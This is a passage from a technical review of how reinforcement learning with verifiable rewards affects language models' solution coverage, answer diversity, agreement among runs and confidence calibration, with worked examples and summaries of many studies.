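Coverage can fall even if training adds some new solutions, but Yue and colleagues argue that it adds practically none, because the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. Their evidence is a perplexity test on two AIME 2024 problems. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, then measured how well the base model predicted each response. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own most typical responses.

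Two problems are far too few for a general conclusion. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, which can hide one improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. The base model would almost never produce this solution, yet that token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%.

#### Problems that become solvable

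Yuan and colleagues looked directly for problems that a model could solve only after training. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B 256 times on each problem in AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. It solved 711 problems at least once and never solved the other 265. They repeated the test at several points during 20 epochs of RLVR. The table shows the trained model's number of correct runs for problems gained and the base model's for problems lost.

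| Correct runs out of 256 | Gained by epoch 2 (of 265) | Gained by epoch 20 (of 265) | Lost by epoch 20 (of 711) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

Many of the single successes are probably noise. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and there is one success in the 512 runs before and after training, it is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. If there are five, the chance that all of them fall in the second half is

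C(256, 5) / C(512, 5) ≈ 0.03

By this standard, training ended with three fairly clear gains and 32 fairly clear losses. With 265 problems to choose from, even the three gains could be chance. Yuan and colleagues also report that the trained model solved 134 of the 265 at one or more of six checkpoints, but each extra checkpoint gave it another 256 tries. The 68 it solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints are stronger evidence.

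Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR enables a model to solve new problems, but that larger losses hide these gains. Deng and colleagues also found both gains and losses when they compared models on 60 AIME problems with 640 runs each. But the evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for lasting gains. The gains, like the base model's successes, could also be lucky guesses, because Yuan and colleagues checked only the answers. Their rule accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, so a single run could offer more than one guess.

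#### Training only on failures

In Yuan and colleagues' other test, coverage rose after training only on problems with no success in eight runs. This doesn't show that training created new solutions, because the model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% has a success rate of about 1.8% per run, so eight runs will all fail 87% of the time.

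These updates could only make failed attempts less likely, so the extra coverage probably came from solutions that the model could already write occasionally and that became more likely as common mistakes became rarer. This still improves what repeated sampling can find, but it isn't strong evidence that the model learned a new method.

#### The ProRL claim

Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced ProRL, claim in their paper's title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, Liu and colleagues reported new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early and covered too few subjects for the models to explore properly.

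Critics object that ProRL started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The later RLVR may have brought out abilities that came from those solutions, so the comparison can't show what RLVR would add to a model that had only been pretrained. This limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because if the ProRL model can solve a problem that the distilled model can't, the later training still produced a gain. Critics also point out that pass@16, which the paper emphasizes, can improve even if pass@k falls at much larger k.

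In Wu and colleagues' counts, losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one over thousands of runs, even with the same distilled starting model. Coverage did rise on some puzzle tasks of a kind that ProRL had trained on. RLVR may well add solutions when a model gets enough practice on a narrow type of task, but there is little evidence so far that it does so more generally.

### Reading a fall in coverage

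In mathematics, especially where the answers are short numbers, some of the lost solutions will be guesses, errors that cancelled out or remembered answers, but others are probably sound. The clearest evidence for real losses comes from code and from Countdown, where Zhou and Li's program could check the whole calculation, not just the result. Their models could often complete a lost solution when given its first step, so even a real loss may mean that the model no longer starts a method it can still use.

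Nobody has measured how many of the lost solutions in mathematics came from sound reasoning and how many from luck. To measure this, researchers would need to collect the problems that only the base model solves and have people judge the solutions without knowing which model wrote them. They would also need to judge the solutions to problems that only the trained model solves, because those can be lucky too.

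The lost solutions that used sound reasoning are evidence against the idea that RLVR merely replaces guesses with firmer answers. But they are weak evidence about how firm the trained model's remaining answers are, because it could lose a sound solution to one problem while its answer to another becomes firmer.

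## How much of the added agreement is only higher accuracy?

On a problem with one right answer, all correct runs agree, while wrong runs can give different answers. If a model becomes more accurate, its runs will therefore usually agree more, even if nothing else about it changes. This fits the results from Wu and colleagues, in which answer-level entropy fell most in the models whose accuracy rose most.

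To separate the two effects, let p be the model's accuracy on a problem, and let w_j be the share of its wrong runs that give wrong answer j. The right answer then has probability p, and wrong answer j has probability (1 − p)w_j. Putting these into the formula for answer-level entropy and collecting terms gives

answer-level entropy = h(p) + (1 − p)W

Here h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether a run will be right, and W = −Σ_j w_j log w_j is the entropy among the wrong answers alone. The agreement rate splits in a similar way:

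agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)² Σ_j w_j²

The table applies both formulas to invented cases in which the wrong answers are equally common.

| Case | Accuracy | Different wrong answers | Answer-level entropy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 10 | 2.05 | 0.196 |
| More accurate, same errors | 0.7 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.499 |
| More accurate, fewer errors to choose from | 0.7 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.535 |
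| Same accuracy as base, fewer errors to choose from | 0.4 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.340 |

Raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.303 to the agreement rate. Then cutting the number of distinct wrong answers from ten to two adds only 0.036, although this is a large change in how the model errs. The effect is small because the change affects agreement only when both runs are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. Entropy is more sensitive to this change. It falls by 0.75 with the accuracy gain and by another 0.48 with the narrower errors.

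These shares depend on the order of the steps, so there's no single correct figure for how much of the added agreement is due to accuracy. If the errors had narrowed first, as in the last row, the narrowing would have added 0.144 and the accuracy gain 0.195. The spread among the wrong answers avoids this problem, because accuracy isn't part of its calculation. It is also relevant to the rival readings, because a model that has only concentrated its sampling should repeat its mistakes more, as well as its correct answers.

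Higher accuracy can reduce agreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 95% of its runs and the right one in the rest, its agreement rate is 0.905. Raising its accuracy from 5% to 30% lowers the rate to 0.58. If the mix of wrong answers stays fixed, a small increase from accuracy p raises agreement only if p/(1 − p) is larger than the agreement rate among the wrong runs. With ten equally common wrong answers, p must be above about 9%.

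### What the published entropies imply

Wu and colleagues report accuracy and answer-level entropy for each benchmark, but not the entropy among wrong answers. The first formula still bounds it. The average of h(p) over a benchmark is at least zero and, because h is concave, at most h at the average accuracy. Let p and H now stand for the benchmark's average accuracy and entropy. Then the average entropy among wrong answers, with each problem weighted by its number of wrong runs, lies between (H − h(p))/(1 − p) and H/(1 − p).

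For most pairs of models, these limits are too wide to show a change. They are most informative for DAPO-32B, whose entropy fell the most. The table compares the lowest possible value for its base model with the highest possible value after training, so training must have narrowed the spread of its errors in any row where the last column is smaller.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Answer-level entropy | Base: wrong-answer entropy at least | DAPO-32B: wrong-answer entropy at most |
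|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.1 → 51.3 | 2.37 → 1.12 | 2.32 | 2.30 |
| AMC 2023 | 55.2 → 92.8 | 1.32 → 0.09 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| MATH500 | 75.8 → 80.8 | 0.68 → 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Minerva | 24.6 → 32.5 | 2.27 → 0.96 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.4 → 49.2 | 1.41 → 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The result is clearest on Minerva, where the base model's wrong runs were at least as varied as an even spread over nine or ten answers, and the trained model's were at most as varied as an even spread over about four. On AIME and OlympiadBench the margins are too small to mean much, and on MATH500 the wrong answers could have become either more or less varied.

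Part of such a fall could occur because the wrong runs are distributed differently across problems. On Minerva, this can't be the main cause unless training made the model less accurate on many problems. The average of (1 − p)W fell by at least 0.75. With 32 runs, W can't be higher than log 32, or 3.47. If no problem got less accurate and each kept its mix of errors, an accuracy gain of 8 points could therefore lower the average by at most 0.28.

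Wu and colleagues' method of extracting answers is a bigger worry. Many Minerva answers are free-form, and if the matching treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, a model that began using one format consistently would seem to give a narrower range of answers. They also counted all unfinished runs as the same answer, which could distort either figure.

Agreement can rise with almost no gain in accuracy, as it did for AceReason-14B on Minerva. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.2%, which is about a quarter of an extra correct run per problem out of 32 runs, while answer-level entropy fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Turning one wrong run into a right one lowers a problem's entropy by at most 0.14, so if no problem got less accurate, the extra correct runs explain less than 0.04 of the fall. Either the wrong answers became less varied, or the model became more reliable on some problems and less reliable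 on others. Yue and colleagues saw success rates diverge in this way on the same benchmark with a different model.

### Questions the model has not solved

Accuracy can't explain a loss of variety on questions where every run is wrong. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked at such questions during training. Each epoch samples n runs on every question, so after t epochs the model has had nt tries at each question. They drew the same number of runs from the unchanged base model. Then they compared how many questions the two models had solved so far and how many different answers each model had given, counting mathematically equivalent answers as the same.

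They did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of training questions, 7,500 from MATH and 3,840 harder ones from the DAPO data. At first, the model in training solved questions faster than the base model did. Its progress then slowed more than the base model's, and it ended up solving fewer questions in the same number of tries. It also gave fewer distinct answers on average, including on questions it had not yet solved.

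The last result is surprising because a GRPO group with no correct runs contributes nothing to the update. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model would have kept answering its unsolved questions as the base model did. Song and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Their training also penalized drift from the base model on every question, but that penalty should preserve variety.

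The totals include the first epoch, when the model had barely changed, so they probably understate how narrow the spread of its answers had become by the end of training.

#### Limits of the comparison

The two averages for unsolved questions cover different questions. Song and colleagues determine which questions are unsolved separately for each model, so late in training the trained model's list includes some that the base model has solved. If these questions tend to get fewer different wrong answers than the ones neither model solves, the trained model's average will be lower even if training hasn't narrowed its answers at all.

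The lists can differ a lot. In the 20-epoch experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the trained model failed 379 test problems in all 256 runs, but the base model had solved 152 of them. A comparison restricted to questions that neither model had solved would settle the matter. Song and colleagues had a suitable set of questions, which the base model failed 512 times in a row, but their comparison covers only the two easier sets.

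Counting different answers also doesn't measure agreement, because over hundreds of runs the count depends heavily on rare answers. A model could stop giving twenty answers that each had a probability of 0.1% with almost no effect on how often two runs match.

The wrong answers also varied. In groups of eight runs, the GRPO-trained model gave an average of 4.8 different answers to questions it had never solved and 2.3 to questions it had solved. If six or seven answers were equally likely, eight runs would produce about 4.8 different answers, and the agreement rate would be about 0.15. Song and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for the base model.

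#### Why the narrowing can spread

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimated how much of the change in a model's output on one question comes from the other questions in the batch, through the parameters they share. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change for two Qwen3 models. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with batches of 64, it accounted for 0.83%. The model's output on a question that contributes nothing to the update will therefore change almost as much as its output on one that does.

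These changes may well be improvements. Wilson and colleagues took 76 training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and calculated the effect of an update that rewarded runs for matching the most common answer, whether or not it was right. Even this update should raise the probability of a correct answer on 82% of them, because of what the model learned from the other questions in the batch. Those other questions helped about as much when the rewards came from the correct answers. A model might therefore give fewer different answers to an unsolved question because training on other questions has taught it to avoid certain mistakes. But the calculation covers only one of the many small steps in full training.

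*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the opposite effect, which it calls negative interference, where learning to solve some problems makes the model assign less probability to correct solutions of others. This interference grew during training, while average pass@256 across four benchmarks fell. The paper also reports that models could come to rely on one strategy across different problems. The two results are compatible, since an update that helps most questions can harm the rest. Together they mean that when variety falls on an unsolved question, the model may have ruled out errors, or it may have dropped an approach that would eventually have worked.

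### Separating failed runs from successful ones

Yu and colleagues extend the split between right and wrong answers to whole responses. If Y is a complete response, including its reasoning, then

H(Y) = h(p) + p H(Y | right) + (1 − p) H(Y | wrong)

where the last two entropies measure how varied the responses are among right runs and among wrong ones. The formula for answer-level entropy is the special case in which only the final answer counts, so that right runs don't vary at all.

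They then separate the right runs with sound reasoning from the rest and group the sound ones by solution strategy, Z:

H(Y | right, sound) = H(Z | right, sound) + average of H(Y | Z, right, sound)

The first term on the right measures the variety of strategies, and the second measures the variety in how the model writes out the same strategy. Total entropy can therefore fall without the model losing any correct strategy, if it fails less often, fails in fewer ways, or writes in a more uniform style. It can also fall because the model stops using some correct strategies.

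Their count of strategies covers only sound, correct runs, so a rise in accuracy doesn't automatically reduce it. The count still fell at least slightly at every endpoint they could report, so training narrowed the range of correct solutions as well as the errors. This loss can't have made final answers agree more, because all the strategies counted lead to the same answer. It may matter more for coverage. GTPO, the algorithm that kept the fewest strategies, also had the lowest pass@64 on MATH500 at both model sizes, and pass@64 tended to be higher for models that kept more strategies. That comparison covers only six trained models at one size and five at the other.

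#### Uncertainty in failed runs

Yu and colleagues also compared token-level entropy in failed and successful runs. Failed runs had higher average entropy at all 12 endpoints they show. Since failed runs come more often from hard questions, they repeated the comparison on questions with at least eight failed and eight successful runs, which left between 40 and 57 of their 200 test prompts. The ratio of entropy in failed runs to entropy in successful runs was still above one in all 12 cases, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10. The other two were models trained with GTPO, which drives entropy close to zero early in training.

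Because of this difference, average token-level entropy falls when accuracy rises, simply because there are fewer failed runs in the average:

average token-level entropy = p H_right + (1 − p) H_wrong

But the effect is probably small. In one of Song and colleagues' GRPO-trained models, token-level entropy was 0.080 for correct runs and 0.096 for incorrect ones. At those values, going from no correct runs to all correct runs would lower average entropy by only a sixth. Jin and colleagues measured a far larger fall under ordinary GRPO, so higher accuracy explains only a small part of entropy collapse.

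Yu and colleagues compared models only after training, so their results can't show how much variety the failed runs had lost. Jin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO and found that the trained model gave a higher average probability per token to its incorrect responses as well as its correct ones. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), which tracked Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training, suggests that early in training, penalties for wrong reasoning help by shrinking the range of possible errors.

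These results make it likely that RLVR narrows wrong responses too. They don't establish that wrong responses reach the same answer more often, because token-level and answer-level entropy can move in different directions. The evidence from Yu and colleagues is also limited. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 models for only one epoch with one random seed, and used a model to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

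### Do wrong runs agree more after training?

Published counts of repeated wrong answers mostly describe a model at one point in training. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 24 independent runs per problem on MATH500. Among the wrong runs, 45.7% of Qwen3-8B's and 47.4% of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's repeated an earlier wrong answer. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, 77% of Qwen's failed programs and 78% of Olmo's produced exactly the same failing test output as an earlier one. Repeated errors are common, but these figures don't show whether training made them more common. The rate also depends on how many wrong runs each problem has, since the first one can't be a repeat.

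*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares models on questions where the majority vote was wrong. The wrong runs often gave the same answer, and did so more in models built for reasoning. This would be expected if RLVR concentrates sampling on fewer answers, but these models differ from others in more than RLVR. Choosing questions with a wrong majority also favours those on which wrong runs agree.

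Wilson and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after measurement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 16 runs per question and tracked the share of runs that gave the most common answer to their question, minus the share that were correct. The two shares are equal when the most common answer is correct, so any gap comes from questions where a wrong answer is the most common. The gap measures how far that wrong answer leads the correct one.

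When training rewarded correct answers, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. In a second run that rewarded the most common answer instead, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15. So the measure does detect growing agreement on wrong answers when training encourages it, and ordinary RLVR showed almost no such growth overall.

The gap can stay the same even if runs agree more strongly on wrong answers, provided they do so on fewer questions. Suppose a wrong answer is the most common on 30% of questions, and on those questions 40% of runs give it while 10% give the right answer. The gap is then 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09. If training cuts the share of such questions to 20% but raises the wrong answer's share on them to 55%, with the right answer still at 10%, the gap is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 0.09 again. Something like this may have happened, because a wrong answer won the vote less often after training.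 On MATH500, the accuracy of a 64-run majority vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% after 20 steps. Twenty steps is also a short training run, and much of the loss of coverage in other experiments came later.

None of these studies reports the agreement rate among wrong runs, Σ_j w_j², on the same questions before and after RLVR. Researchers who have saved the answers from both versions of a model could calculate it without new training for every question that each version gets wrong several times. They would need to use equal numbers of wrong runs from each version and leave out unfinished runs.

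## Does agreement still separate right answers from wrong ones?

Someone without an answer key can ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer more if most runs agree. This works only if runs agree more on questions the model gets right. RLVR raises agreement on many questions, including some where the most common answer is wrong, so agreement could become a less reliable sign of correctness even as the model becomes more accurate.

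### Calibration and separation in an invented example

The vote share is the proportion of runs that give the most common answer. It is well calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 90% of the questions where its vote share is 0.9. The table gives invented results for 100 questions before and after training.

| Stage | Questions | Vote share | Most common answer right | Accuracy |
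|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 0.90 | 36 | 90% |
| Before | 60 | 0.40 | 24 | 40% |
| After | 80 | 0.95 | 64 | 80% |
| After | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 40% |

Training raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the questions by vote share, takes the absolute difference between vote share and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size. Before training, the ECE is 0. Afterwards it is

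0.8 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.14

A user who knew about this error could correct for it by reading 0.95 as 0.80 and 0.50 as 0.40. But the vote share also separates right answers from wrong ones less well than it did before training, and relabelling can't fix that. Now 16 wrong answers have a high vote share, up from 4 before training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example it falls from 0.75 to 0.66.

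If a model gave the same answer in every run on every question, its vote share would always be 1. Its ECE would then equal its error rate, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Researchers also measure a model's confidence in two other ways. Response probability is the probability the model assigns to the text of one response, often averaged over its tokens. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The measures can differ. If a model always gives the same answer but words it in a thousand different ways, that answer has a vote share of 1, but each wording has a low probability, and the model may still state a confidence of 60%.

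### Calibration before and after RLVR

Jin and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually gave its right responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. They then repeated the training with an added term that either penalized or rewarded entropy. Penalizing entropy made the model more overconfident by this measure, and rewarding it made the model less overconfident. Across the four runs, the more severe the entropy collapse, the more overconfident the model was.

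That match follows partly from how the measure is defined. The average log-probability of a model's own tokens is roughly minus its token-level entropy, so keeping entropy high also keeps these probabilities low. When entropy is close to zero, the averages for right and wrong responses are both close to zero, so the gap between them has to narrow. Right responses could still rank above wrong ones, but only a ranking measure such as AUROC would show whether they do.

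Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report such measures for Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. They trained it with GRPO and tested both response probability and stated confidence on five mathematics benchmarks. Because ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, they added positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The table averages their figures across the five benchmarks, and two of these averages differ slightly from those printed in the paper.

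| Measure | Response probability: before → after | Stated confidence: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.0 → 60.4 | 46.4 → 57.4 |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The main evidence of growing overconfidence is the rise in PCE for response probability, from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues attribute these figures to AIME 2024, but their table lists them as averages over all five benchmarks. For AIME 2024 alone, the table shows PCE rising from 0.431 to 0.505 and ECE falling from 0.461 to 0.370.

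These last figures don't fit the paper's formula, which makes PCE one part of ECE, so PCE can't exceed ECE. Perhaps Ma and colleagues averaged over only the responses in the overconfident groups. PCE would then measure how large the overconfidence was where it occurred, but not how common it was. The response probabilities, which averaged about 0.88 at the start of training and more than 0.98 at the end, also seem not to fit the formula given for them. That formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so a 1,000-token response could reach 0.88 only if its tokens had a typical probability of about 0.9999. The figures look more like averages per token.

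AUROC doesn't depend on any grouping, so it is easier to interpret. After training, AUROC for stated confidence fell on all five benchmarks, to an average only slightly better than chance, although ECE improved on all five. Stated confidence was closer to the model's accuracy overall but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLVR doesn't always make confidence less informative, however. For response probability, AUROC fell on four benchmarks but rose on AMC 2023. AUROC also rose on three code benchmarks after GRPO, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

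#### Agreement between answers

There is less evidence about agreement itself. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They tested the models on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult. They took 16 answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and computed a confidence score from the entropy of the groups:

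confidence = exp(−entropy)

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 1/m if m answers are equally common. It depends on the same counts as the vote share but is usually lower. If 12 runs give one answer and 4 give another, the vote share is 0.75 and the score is 0.57.

Ordinary RLVR barely changed how well this score was calibrated. The average ECE went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. For Llama, the effect differed between datasets. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, where AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809. It did so less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, where AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696 and ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169.

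Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA rose only from 23.6% to 25.5%, so its training may have been too weak to change its calibration much. These questions also mostly test whether a model remembers facts. In mathematics, where RLVR changes accuracy far more, the vote share could behave differently.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

A comparison of commercial models seems to point the other way. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probabilities from United States life tables. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for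 the other six.

The two groups made about equally good guesses, with average success probabilities of 54.2% and 52.8%. But the reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, compared with 66.5% for the others, and it also changed much more when the task became harder.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two Llama models, so the groups also differed in size, age and training data. The task is also unusual, because the uncertainty is about how long people live, and a model can estimate that uncertainty by reasoning step by step from what it knows about mortality. Judging whether its own proof contains a mistake is a different skill. Michael and colleagues also note that the models may have seen the life tables during training.

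Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on question sets ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. Having a model look for flaws in its earlier reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two studies are compatible, because Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, which could be overconfident and still be better calibrated than other models.

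### Training on agreement without an answer key

Some researchers train without an answer key and reward agreement directly. In majority-vote training, a run gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one in its group and 0 otherwise. Other methods reward a model for being certain, for example by giving higher rewards to responses with low token-level entropy. Neither kind of reward contains any information about which answers are right.

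Suppose five of eight runs give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and one gives something else. With an answer key, GRPO would reinforce the two right runs. With a majority-vote reward, the five runs that share the wrong answer get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three, including the two right ones, get −1.29, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

#### How a wrong majority locks in

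In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse this process using the ideal solution for training that penalizes drift. If each round penalizes drift from the model at the start of that round, an ideal round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β), where β is again the weight of the penalty.

Suppose one wrong answer to a question has probability 0.40, the right answer 0.35 and another wrong answer 0.25. With β = 1, three rounds raise the leading wrong answer to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, while the right answer falls to 0.04. Actual training steps move only part of the way towards each ideal solution, but He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as it remains the most common and keeps gaining. Its vote share therefore also rises towards 1, even when the answer is wrong.

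The answer that starts out second most probable can still win. In a group of eight runs, it can get the most votes by chance, and training then reinforces it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the odds for a simple case in which every answer is a single token with its own score. The chance that the runner-up wins depends on the initial gap between the top two scores divided by the square root of the step size. In one of their simulations, with ten possible answers, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By their formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, because smaller steps average out more of the chance variation in the early votes.

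In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that makes a less common answer less likely can also lower the probability of one of the most common answers. The answer that starts out most likely can lose its lead this way. Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions by training three models on multiple-choice questions, and counted a question as decided once an answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and in none of them did another answer become more likely than the one that had reached 95%. The models answered with one token and no written reasoning, so the exact probabilities may not carry over to long solutions.

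#### Why accuracy can still rise

When the most common answer is right, a majority-vote reward and an answer key give every run the same reward, so their updates differ only on questions where the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain why those questions can do little harm in a large batch. The useful parts of the updates tend to point in the same direction across questions, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. The errors point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. With four times as many questions, the useful part is about four times as large and the error only twice as large.

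They tested this by corrupting the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measuring the cosine between the expected update and the update from a perfect answer key. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the estimated cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which marked long correct responses as wrong and short wrong ones as correct, lowered it to 0.29. Majority voting should therefore do more damage where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions.

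Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. A majority vote of the original model's runs was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH500. After majority-vote training, the vote was right on 13 of these, about three times as many changes as resampling alone would produce. The training hadn't included these problems, so the corrections came from what the model learned on other problems.

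Across all of MATH500, majority-vote training raised single-run accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points for training with the answer key. It raised the accuracy of a 64-run vote much less, from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with the answer key raised it to 84.5%. So in this short experiment, most of the gain in single-run accuracy didn't require knowing which answers were right. The model often favoured the right answer already and came to give it more consistently, as the concentrated-sampling reading predicts. That reading doesn't explain why the answer key improved the vote more, because concentrating the answers to a question doesn't change which one is most common. Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models may gain less from majority-vote training.

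#### When the gains run out

He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with an answer key on AIME and AMC problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team varied the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of runs, but almost every setting eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

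Rewards for certainty failed in different ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response favoured very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with great certainty. A model can therefore become more certain by these measures without improving its answer.

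He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for high average log-probability. The answer under greedy decoding changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model's existing answer more probable.

They also trained on six problems where the rewarded response was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved in the first experiment, where the model's most probable responses had usually been right, so a general increase in certainty may have been enough to correct them. Training on wrong answers can therefore improve answers to other problems, but two problems chosen in this way aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

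### Rewards that include calibration

A correctness-only reward pays a wrong answer 0 whether the model expresses great confidence or none. Damani and colleagues changed this in a method called RLCR, which has the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after each answer. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.2 earns −0.04. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

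p² − (c − p)²

which is highest when the stated confidence equals p. It then rises with p, so the model has no reason to give worse answers in order to be better calibrated.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.14 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after GRPO, and AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.53. RLCR's average accuracy was about one point lower than that of GRPO with stated confidence, but on AIME 2024 it was seven points lower, or about two problems.

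Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. An overconfident model needs to lower its confidence, but right responses tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more probable raises average confidence. Their derivation leaves out that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence. Still, separating the two goals helped. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration. It reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

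A model can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, and ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Because these low values were rare, they received little reinforcement, as rare solution paths do. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva than on MATH500, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that first using supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values improved both calibration and separation under five reinforcement learning methods.

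#### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

A model can state its confidence more accurately without any change in how often its answers agree. Yu, Niu and colleagues trained agreement directly with a method called CSR (calibration with semantic reward). It adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. For a right run, this reward is the fraction of the other runs that agree with it, and for a wrong run, it is the fraction that disagree. If five of eight runs give the same wrong answer and three are right, each wrong run earns an added reward of 3/7. If the five wrong answers all differ, each earns 1.

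The table gives averages over the four question sets.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 41.6 | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama, RLVR | 44.9 | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama, CSR | 43.0 | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen, before training | 33.2 | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, RLVR | 33.8 | 0.258 | 0.782 |
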